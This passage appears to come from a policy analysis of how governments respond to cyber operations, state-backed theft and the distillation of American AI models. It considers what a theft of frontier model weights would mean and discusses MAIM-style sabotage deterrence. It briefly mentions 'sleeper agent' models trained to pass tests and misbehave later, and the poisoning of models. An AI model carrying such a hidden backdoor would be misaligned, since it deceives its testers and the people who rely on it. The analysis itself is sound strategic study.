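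Restraint therefore lasted through the kind of acute crisis that Healey thought might end it, which counts against the more alarming version of his argument. But Russia also refrained from attacking NATO for supplying weapons that killed Russian soldiers, so its tolerance of American hacking is weak evidence about cyber operations in particular. The simplest explanation is the balance of power, including nuclear weapons on both sides.

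NATO members have also held back when the attacker had no nuclear weapons. Iranian hackers damaged the Albanian government's systems in 2022 because Albania hosted Iranian dissidents. Albania considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. Another cyber attack followed within days. Nuclear deterrence can't explain Albania's restraint, but the limited damage could.

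The Viasat attack came at the start of a war, as Healey and Jervis expect of major cyber attacks. But it only weakly supports their escalation inversion, because Russia had already decided to invade and wasn't choosing hacking as a step short of war.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government revealed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure, including networks on Guam, where the United States has large military bases. Their targets included communications, energy, transport and water systems, but they caused no known damage. In February 2024 US agencies said the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years, and judged that they were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war.

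The United States named China, told companies how to search for the intruders, and obtained a court order that let the FBI delete malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. China publicly denied involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted at responsibility in a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present understood this as a warning over Taiwan. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that revealing an exploit destroys its value. If China was issuing a warning, though, it lost little by hinting at its access, because the United States had already discovered it.

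The restraint in this case does not favour one position, because it has several possible explanations. The hackers damaged nothing, China is a nuclear power, and the United States also breaks into foreign networks. Attribution was not a serious obstacle once investigators had found the hackers. Borghard and Lonergan said defenders might discover such footholds before a crisis. These defenders did, but it took them years. There has not yet been a crisis that shows what either government would do if China used its remaining access.

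### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The fighting with Iran is the best-documented use of cyber operations by a stronger side in open war. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Cyber Command helped blind Iranian air defences while American aircraft bombed nuclear sites. The bombing, rather than the cyber operation, did the lasting damage. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* describes the cyber contest between Israel and Iran in that war as mainly a fight over information, in which Iranian hackers turned from spying to leaking what they had stolen.

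Cyber operations had more influence on the opening of the 2026 war. Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and to its mobile phone networks. Uren, citing the Financial Times, says this access helped confirm that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei was meeting senior officials on 28 February, and that the meeting determined when the attack began. Another operation disrupted phones near the compound so that Khamenei's guards could not receive warnings of the air strike that killed him. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, describing Cyber Command as among the "first movers".

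Hacking therefore affected the timing of the war and probably the success of its first strike, but there is no sign that it caused the decision to attack. Its usefulness faded quickly, because people stop following their normal routines once bombs fall. Uren says Iran cut off most of its own internet access about four hours in, though CSIS says it is unclear who was responsible. This supports Gartzke's view that cyber attacks matter most when force follows immediately.

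Iran's hackers struck back but did not change the course of the war. Fortune (2026) reported that some Israelis fleeing a missile strike received texts offering information about shelters, with a link that installed spyware. Hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, calling themselves Handala, wiped systems at Stryker, an American medical technology company. The FBI responded by seizing four of the group's web domains, according to JISS's *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*. CSIS suggests that bombing and the internet shutdown had weakened Iran's hackers. A government already at war also has less need to use hacking instead of force, and CSIS adds that physical weapons were quicker to use than a destructive cyber attack.

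It is hard to tell whether Iranian hacking intensified, because the period covered by the 2026 count is unclear. *Israel accuses Iran of 'intensifying' cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (The News International, 2026) reports that Israel's cyber chief counted about 1,600 incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 in the 2026 war. If the 2026 count covers the four months to late June, incidents fell from about 53 a day to 40. If it covers only the forty days before the April ceasefire, they more than doubled, to 120 a day.

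The most serious test came in the United States on 26 and 27 July 2026, less than three weeks after a ceasefire had collapsed, when hackers got into the control systems of more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) describes similar attacks across the country. US officials warned that hackers were changing passwords to lock out operators. Minnesota did not ask residents to change their water use. A 2023 attack by a group linked to Iran had disrupted some customers more, cutting off water to 180 of them for two days, as Derbyshire and colleagues note.

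Officials suspected Iran within days, but Trump said he didn't think it was responsible and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" government, according to ABC News' *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks* (2026). The governor, a Democrat, replied that Trump knew exactly who had done it. According to *The Iran War Hits Home* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus, federal investigators had still not formally named a culprit by 11 August. The episode supports the Lonergans' claim that uncertainty lets leaders avoid retaliating, even when the public knows about an attack and has a suspect. Trump may simply have wanted to criticise a political opponent, but uncertainty about who was responsible allowed him to blame one.

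These attacks may not have been a response to the renewed fighting. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) reports that they took months to prepare, so the hackers probably began before the ceasefire collapsed. In June, Handala had claimed to have breached California water systems in retaliation for an American air strike on Iranian reservoirs. Iranian state media reported the claim (Press TV, 2026, *Handala hacks California water systems in warning after US strike*), but it is unverified. In August, Iran threatened hacks and global internet cuts if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*).

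In both wars, states mostly used hacking to prepare for military force or respond to it, and there is no documented case of a hack causing a new round of bombing. That supports the Lonergans' argument. But the wars also strengthen Acton's. Cyber operations accompanied American attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. A government that finds an intruder in its air defences, or in radars that are also used to detect nuclear missiles, now has better reason to expect an attack within hours.

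### Why the victims held back

Comparing the cases makes some explanations for restraint less likely.

| Cyber operation | When the victim could identify the attacker | Stronger side | Known deaths | Force in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Suspected in 2010, detailed account in 2012 | Attackers | None | No |
| Floods of traffic at US banks | During the campaign | Victim | None | No |
| US operation against Iran, June 2019 | Within days | Attacker | None | No |
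| Viasat, effects in NATO countries | Suspected at once, formally blamed after 11 weeks | Neither clearly | None | No |
| Volt Typhoon | Once investigators found it, after years in some networks | Neither clearly | None | No |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Suspected within days, no formal finding two weeks later | Victim | None | None announced, but already at war |

Limited damage is the best single explanation for the restraint, since nobody died in any of these cases. Slow attribution doesn't explain every case, because Iran held back in 2019 even though it knew within days who was responsible. Weakness doesn't either, because the United States held back after the bank attacks. But all of these attacks were cyber operations, so we can't tell from the table whether states held back because the damage was limited or because the attacks were carried out by cyber means.

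In 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American drone worth about $220 million but killed nobody, and Trump cancelled retaliatory air strikes. Six months later, a rocket killed one American, and the United States bombed the militia it blamed. Both attacks were physical, so loss of life seems to have mattered more than the means of attack or the financial loss. Two events can't prove this, but they suggest that a cyber attack that killed people could be much more likely to provoke military retaliation than earlier cyber attacks were.

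Like the incident datasets, these cases include no known attack on nuclear command. Stuxnet damaged a uranium enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Documents that would settle the causes

The most useful records on Stuxnet would be the minutes of Iran's security council from 2010 to 2012. They could show whether slow attribution limited Iran's response, because officials wanted to retaliate but couldn't prove who was responsible, or whether the balance of power mattered more, because they were sure and feared an American attack. The orders for the attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks would show whether Iran meant them as a reply to Stuxnet.

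The White House options papers from June 2019 would show whether officials offered Trump the cyber operation before he cancelled the air strikes, and whether he treated it as a replacement for them. Iranian military logs would show whether commanders noticed the failures and expected bombing. For the Hamas strike, an Israeli target list from before the hacking attempt would show whether the building was already a target.

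Russian intelligence reports on American hacking in 2022 would show whether Putin knew about it and chose to tolerate it. The orders behind Volt Typhoon would show whether China meant to deter the United States, delay its forces or attack first. Researchers would also need the intelligence on the water systems that Trump had seen by 31 July 2026. If it clearly identified Iran, he chose to ignore Iran's role, but otherwise slow attribution may have constrained him.

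## How governments have answered state-backed theft from companies

Most of the attacks in those cases were meant to disrupt or destroy something. A state that stole an AI model's weights would be copying a company's property, and governments have years of experience with hackers who steal from companies. The closest precedents are China's theft of American trade secrets, North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency, and the 2026 dispute over Chinese firms that copied the abilities of American AI models.

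### Chinese hackers and American trade secrets

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including US Steel and the nuclear engineering firm Westinghouse. The United States had never before brought such charges against another state's officials. China denied the accusations and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the officers has stood trial in the United States.

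In August 2015 US officials told the Washington Post that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from state-backed theft. On 25 September Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give companies a commercial advantage.

This understanding did not cover other spying. Chinese hackers had recently copied files on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel agency, and James Clapper, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, said those agencies wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. Whether the understanding covered the theft of an AI model could depend on who used the model. If China gave it to a Chinese company to sell, that would break the understanding, but if an intelligence agency kept it for its own use, China could call the theft ordinary espionage.

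The understanding probably did little to reduce theft. FireEye, a US security company, studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were Chinese and found that their intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. That timing makes the indictments a likelier cause than the understanding, but Xi was also reorganising China's armed forces at the time, and some hackers may have got better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement.

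Whatever caused the lull, it didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits it had agreed to. The next month US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign against dozens of technology companies, and linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security.

The United States also responded with tariffs. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative named the hacking of companies as one of four Chinese practices that justified them. By September American tariffs covered about $250 billion of Chinese goods, and Chinese tariffs covered about $110 billion of American goods. Nobody can say how much of the trade war was due to hacking, since the other three practices and the trade deficit also contributed. But the trade war probably counts as escalation by RAND's definition,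 and a dataset that records only cyber or only military responses would miss it.

### Six billion dollars from Binance

North Korea's theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is a rough test of whether a government responds more forcefully when hackers take something extremely valuable. The hackers took about $6.3 billion on or about 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

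President Trump said of it, "I'm not concerned," according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026). He added that it wasn't yet clear whether North Korea was responsible, and that the United States would raise the matter with its government if it was. He was less certain than his own investigators, as he had been about the attacks on water systems in July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump was still open to talks with Kim Jong-un.

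The US government focused on recovering the money. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that by 12 November cryptocurrency platforms had frozen about $2.7 billion, and a court had allowed the Justice Department to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the stolen funds. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned by 23 November at more than $2.9 billion, a little under half of what the hackers took.

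The FBI and the Justice Department also disrupted cloud servers that North Korean hackers had used in a separate scheme to lure victims into fake video calls and steal more than $400 million. This was the closest thing to a cyber response, though the FBI didn't know whether the scheme had played any part in the Binance theft.

The diplomatic response was mild. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that the State Department urged other governments to enforce existing sanctions, and that South Korea was considering its own. The US Treasury announced the sanctions in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* the day before the theft, so they weren't a response to it. By early December, neither government was known to have imposed new sanctions or retaliated over the theft.

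North Korea had stolen $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The Binance theft was more than four times as large, and US officials say such thefts pay for North Korea's weapons. The response still consisted mostly of naming the culprit and pursuing the money, which is evidence against the idea that a theft's value alone is enough to provoke the use of force.

It is only one case, though, and an unusual one. Binance isn't an American company. North Korea has nuclear weapons and is already under such heavy sanctions that little is left to add. Five weeks is also a short time, given that Iran may have taken more than two years to answer Stuxnet. Investigators can also freeze and return stolen cryptocurrency, which gives a government something useful to do short of retaliating, but they can't do that with a copied file.

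### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, which sometimes include the stronger model's written-out reasoning. Companies often distill their own models. Leading American developers forbid rivals to distill theirs and restrict access from China.

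In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each said that others had distilled their models on a large scale. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises the disclosures. Anthropic said that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. MiniMax held more than 13 million of those exchanges.

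*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, cites an estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have gone into one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is about one order of magnitude.

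In a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, Reuters described increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". It promised to share information with companies, help them defend themselves, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department also complained formally to Beijing. Uren (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026) thought these steps resembled the ineffective ones the United States had taken during twenty years of Chinese theft. He noted that the memorandum didn't mention tighter controls on chip exports, and suggested the White House may not have wanted to upset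 a coming meeting between Trump and Xi.

Better evidence of such caution came in June. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before exporting controlled technology to them. The administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel made its decision in 2025, before the February disclosures, so the disclosures can't have prompted it. But the delay shows that Washington was worried about escalation even when the penalty was purely economic.

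By late July the United States was threatening sanctions over AI, and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported a warning in return.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms Anthropic had named. The advisory says the firms got access through resellers that hid where requests came from, and through premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

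The advisory is inaccurate on some details. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong. The companies' own disclosures still support the main accusation, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who took what and when.

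### What Washington imposed and how Beijing replied

Several of the six firms had come under US restrictions by December 2026, but the stated reasons were different.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, added to the Entity List | Helping to modernise China's military |
| June 2026 | Alibaba added to the US list of Chinese military companies | Alleged military status |
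| 19 November 2026 | Licences required for Chinese firms to use large amounts of advanced US computing power abroad | Closing a way around chip export controls |
| 24 November 2026 | An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed added to the Entity List | Suspected diversion of AI chips to China |

Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, reports the June decision, and *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives details of the last one. None of these measures was officially a punishment for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the United States had not put any Chinese developer of freely downloadable models on the Entity List for distillation. In April a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify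 and punish those responsible.

Technical defences may have done more than the threats. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites two people familiar with Z.AI who said its next flagship model, due in November, was late. One partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These accounts are anonymous, but they suggest Just Security was too pessimistic in arguing that companies' own defences would not deter Chinese laboratories.

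China's known replies were mostly verbal. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". In June a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). Alibaba denied that its subsidiary had diverted chips and said it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). China is not known to have retaliated specifically over the distillation accusations, perhaps because they had led to no penalty.

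China could retaliate strongly if it chose to. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and the two governments then agreed to suspend the main measures for a year. Just Security also describes controls on critical minerals as China's most consequential option in the distillation dispute.

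For that reason, Just Security's own plan begins with the Entity List, moves on to limited sanctions and bans on cloud computing services, and cuts the firms off from the US financial system only if they continue. At each stage, the United States would tell the firms what they had to do to have the penalties lifted. The plan also discusses criminal charges but describes them as likely to be hard to enforce.

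The three agencies also recommend a less conventional measure, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. That is a kind of deception, but it takes place on the company's own computers. Neither the White House memorandum, the agencies' recommendations nor Just Security's plan calls for hacking the Chinese firms or using force against them. The United States had barely used its strong economic options, so it had little reason to consider force.

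### The public record on stolen weights

The official accusations in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The February disclosures, the April memorandum and the agencies' summary of what the six firms took contain no accusation that a state copied a frontier model's weights. CNAS treats distillation as a way to bypass the weight protections that American companies have paid for. The dispute therefore does not show how a government would react to a confirmed theft of weights.

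The closest court case to a theft of model weights is probably that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors later alleged that he also meant to benefit the Chinese government. The files concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres rather than a model's weights, and Ding was an employee with legitimate access, not a hacker.

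The lack of a public accusation is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A company whose weights were stolen would still have its own copy and might not notice. If it did notice, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and intelligence agencies might prefer to watch the thieves rather than expose them.

### Why distillation is an imperfect comparison

Distilling a model doesn't require breaking into a company's systems. The Chinese firms allegedly used false accounts and resellers, but much of what they used was a service that anyone in a permitted country could buy. That makes the legal case less clear than the one against the army officers in 2014. Just Security notes that it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. American companies also trained their own models on internet material, not always with permission, which makes it harder for them to object when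 others learn from theirs. A government would find it easier to build support for punishing a break-in than for punishing distillation.

Distillation also copies only part of what a model can do. DeepSeek said in 2026 that its V4 model trailed the best models by about three to six months, whereas someone who stole the weights would have the same model immediately. Nobody knows how much of the Chinese firms' progress comes from distillation. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the same model twice to measure it, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

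A distiller also needs continued access, so the victim can still limit the damage. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. A similar update would not help once the weights were stolen. Governments' mild response to distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would react mildly to the loss of a whole model, and weaker still if that model were much more capable than today's.

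The agencies also blamed companies, and said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset counts an operation as a state's only if a government carried it out or approved it, so probable awareness wouldn't be enough. Who was responsible also affects which penalties are likely to work. Z.AI and Moonshot need American chips and foreign customers, so export controls can hurt them. An intelligence agency that had stolen a model's weights would have much less to lose from a trade blacklist, so the United States would have to pressure the Chinese government itself.

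## Which findings carry over to stolen AI model weights

No published survey experiment or wargame appears to have tested how a government would respond if a rival copied a frontier model's weights. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that US policymakers keep running wargames on AI and cyber attacks, but it treats AI as the attacker's tool rather than the thing stolen. Any forecast must therefore be inferred from other cyber operations. For each finding, we have to ask why states held back and whether the same reason would apply to stolen weights.

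### Is it ordinary spying?

The Lonergans found little evidence that espionage leads to escalation, and they think states tacitly accept it. Familiarity probably makes it easier to accept. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that Taiwan's security bureau logged 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day into government networks in 2024, and that people in Taiwan mentioned the figure without real alarm. If officials think of weights as one more trade secret, a theft should lead to accusations, indictments and perhaps trade restrictions, as earlier thefts did.

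Officials who expect AI to decide the next war may see a theft of model weights as closer to the loss of a weapon design. Even the loss of a weapon design has a fairly reassuring precedent. Soviet spies copied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. When the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to his part in the spying a few months later, the United States pressed ahead with a more powerful bomb and did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union had already built its weapon, whereas a government that discovered a theft of weights within days might think it could still stop the thief from using them.

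Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. A state might attack to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. According to RAND's version of the paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, such an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

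Those conditions fit a rival that is pulling ahead, whereas a state that steals weights is usually behind and trying to catch up. The theft ends the victim's lead but leaves both states with the same model. Theft might make war less likely if it reassures a weaker state that would otherwise have attacked the leader's data centres. This is speculative, but it follows from the same reasoning about preventive war.

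The argument from parity is weaker if the thief has more computing power. Weights are useful only when they are run, and a state with twice as many suitable chips could run roughly twice as many copies of the same model. The victim would then have funded its rival's advantage. A thief that is short of chips gets much less from the same file. How alarming a theft is therefore depends partly on factors separate from the intrusion, including export controls and data centres.

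### A permanent copy of a model that ages

Borghard and Lonergan expect restraint partly because victims can usually undo the effects of a cyber operation. That reason doesn't carry over to stolen model weights, because the company has nothing to repair and can't take back the copy.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) examines why publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical rather than strategic effects, and how AI might change that. Stealing weights could have a strategic effect even if hackers got no better at doing damage, because the effect would come from what the thief did with the model afterwards.

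A victim that can't recover stolen weights may want to destroy the thief's copies, but this is hard to do by hacking because the thief needs to keep only one. Suppose the thief has stored the weights in ten places and the victim has a 90 percent chance of deleting each copy, independently of the others. The chance of deleting all ten is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), and with twenty copies it falls to 12 percent. The thief can also train other models on the stolen model's answers, and those models would survive even if the victim deleted every copy of the weights. CNAS (2026) describes a similar spread after distillation, in which one Chinese developer extracts an American model's abilities and other Chinese developers can then learn from that developer.

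The victim could instead attack the computers that run the stolen model. Large data centres are much easier to find than a copied file, but a cyber attack might stop them only briefly. A government that wanted a lasting effect would have reason to consider sabotaging the power supply or bombing the site. This is the main way weight theft could turn espionage into cross-domain escalation, and no known case has tested it.

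Stolen weights probably give only a temporary advantage, even if the thief keeps the copy forever. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra estimates that the company is six to nine months ahead of Chinese models, and says the lead could be about 18 months without distillation. Anthropic has an interest in both claims, since it wants the US government to act against distillation. But if they are roughly right, a model stolen today would be ordinary within a year or two. The advantage could last longer if the model is good enough at AI research to help the thief build its successors.

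Borghard and Lonergan think the slow pace of cyber operations gives states time to calm down. But a victim that catches the theft of model weights early has a reason to act before the thief makes more copies, so the first hours or days could be unusually dangerous. Once the thief has spread the weights widely, the victim gains little by hurrying, and there may again be time for diplomacy.

### A theft with no casualties

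The survey evidence should carry over better to stolen weights. Copying model weights kills nobody, and television pictures of a data centre that still works are unlikely to make viewers angry. Respondents in Shandler and colleagues' study wanted less retaliation for a theft by hackers than for a conventional theft. The SolarWinds poll, about a real case of espionage, found little support for a physical response.

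Leal and Musgrave's results are a reason for some caution, because their respondents treated losses of billions of dollars as seriously as several deaths, and an AI company could plausibly put its loss in the billions. But the US government responded to North Korea's theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 mainly by trying to recover the money, so a large loss alone probably isn't enough to provoke the use of force.

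A lack of public anger also matters less after a theft of model weights than after a blackout. It makes restraint easier for a leader who wants it, but a leader who fears military defeat does not need pressure from voters to escalate. Officials might keep the theft secret, and then the public would have no opinion about it. Public opinion could also change quickly if the thief later used the model in an attack that killed people, though investigators would have to show that the stolen model made a difference.

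### Would access to a laboratory make a state bolder?

In the wargame on nuclear command, only teams with a way into the rival's system used nuclear weapons. Those teams believed they could limit the rival's ability to strike back. Copying a model doesn't reduce the number of missiles the rival can launch, so the result doesn't carry over to theft alone.

This finding might carry over if the intruder could also tamper with a model that the rival's armed forces relied on. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* discusses "sleeper agent" models, which researchers have trained to look harmless in tests and misbehave later. It warns that China could use such techniques against AI systems meant for US infrastructure or defence. A government that thought it had planted a sleeper agent might enter a crisis believing it could switch off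 part of its opponent's military. That belief might well be wrong, as the wargame players were when they built plans around exploits they didn't have.

Even an unaltered copy could give the thief a military advantage if the victim's forces used the same model. The thief could search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail, and the victim might not know. That resembles the secret advantage that worries Gartzke and Lindsay. But unlike an exploit, a stolen model keeps working after the thief admits to having it, so the thief could show the victim what the copy can do and bargain with it.

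The size of the advantage also matters, because the commitment problem becomes serious only if the thief thinks a secret copy of a model raises its chance of winning a war by more than the two sides' combined cost of fighting. In the earlier bargaining example, the two states could not agree because their estimates of each side's chance of winning differed by 0.3 and the combined cost of war was only 0.2. If a secret copy raised the thief's estimate of its own chances from 0.5 to 0.55, the gap would be 0.05, and plenty of deals would still suit both sides.

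The reasoning so far concerns what leaders would have reason to do, but the wargame suggests that access can also make people overconfident. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a copy of the rival's best model, others the ability to alter the rival's model, and others neither.

### Theft, sabotage and shared data centres

Acton worries that a state will mistake espionage in its nuclear systems for preparation to attack. An AI company could make the same mistake, because an intruder with enough access to copy the weights may also be able to change them or corrupt a training run.

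Unlike the operators of a nuclear command system, the company can detect even a tiny change to its weights by comparing them with a copy saved before the break-in. This works only if the saved copy is clean and the company knows when the intruder arrived. Tampering with the training data, or with the software that serves the model to users, would be harder to rule out. Investigators could therefore resolve some of the ambiguity Acton describes, and more of it than they could after an intrusion into a missile network.

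A government that fears for an AI laboratory would usually have more time than one that fears for its nuclear forces, which may have minutes to decide whether to launch. With a laboratory at risk, the government has no comparable weapon to fire before losing it. It could, however, rush a new model into military use without testing it properly, or move unfinished work to a more secure site. Rushing the model into use would be a mild version of the use-it-or-lose-it problem and would create its own dangers.

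Shared data centres bring the entanglement argument closer to Acton's original, though the risk comes mostly from retaliation rather than the theft. A data centre might run chatbots, hospital software and military logistics on the same day. Copying model weights from it needn't interrupt any of these services. But if the victim shut down a data centre in the thief's country to stop the stolen model from running, it could cut off all the other users. Officials there might take the loss of military services as the start of an attack.

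The consequences depend on what else the data centre does. Losing a supply database would be a nuisance in peacetime but serious in a war. The danger Acton describes would arise only if the data centre were linked to nuclear warning or command systems, so governments have a reason to keep those systems out of data centres that a rival might want to disable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

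Some writers expect governments to attack one another's AI projects even without a theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on that expectation. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

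The argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. A rival that builds it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and will endanger everyone if it doesn't. On this view, other states will sabotage the project before either can happen, and once governments understand this, none of them should try to race ahead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes what sabotage could involve, from cyber attacks on AI data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

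Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage with or without an agreed framework, and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists the proposal's main measures: communication and verification, effective methods of sabotage, data centres built far from civilians, and the ability of states to observe each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threatened sabotage may be the default, and describes an escalation ladder from cyber attacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

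RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the US-China race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both might end up doing so even though they would prefer that neither did. These payoffs are illustrative, with the United States' payoff first.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
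|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

Rivals can sometimes escape this trap if they expect further rounds, because each can threaten to stop cooperating. With these payoffs, a state that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Refraining is worthwhile if both sides think each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. A state that expects the next breakthrough to settle the contest has much less to lose by cheating. The RAND paper is more pessimistic and finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of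 a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry less stable.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that had already reached superintelligence might also be able to block an attack. Wildeford is sceptical too, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

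Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, so neither had much reason to try. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. With each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

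He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and protection against AI-related attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side total victory. That is a reasonable guess about the technology, but he accepts that leaders act on what they believe. Leaders who suddenly discovered that a rival had copied the best model might think such a moment had come, even if progress had been gradual until then.

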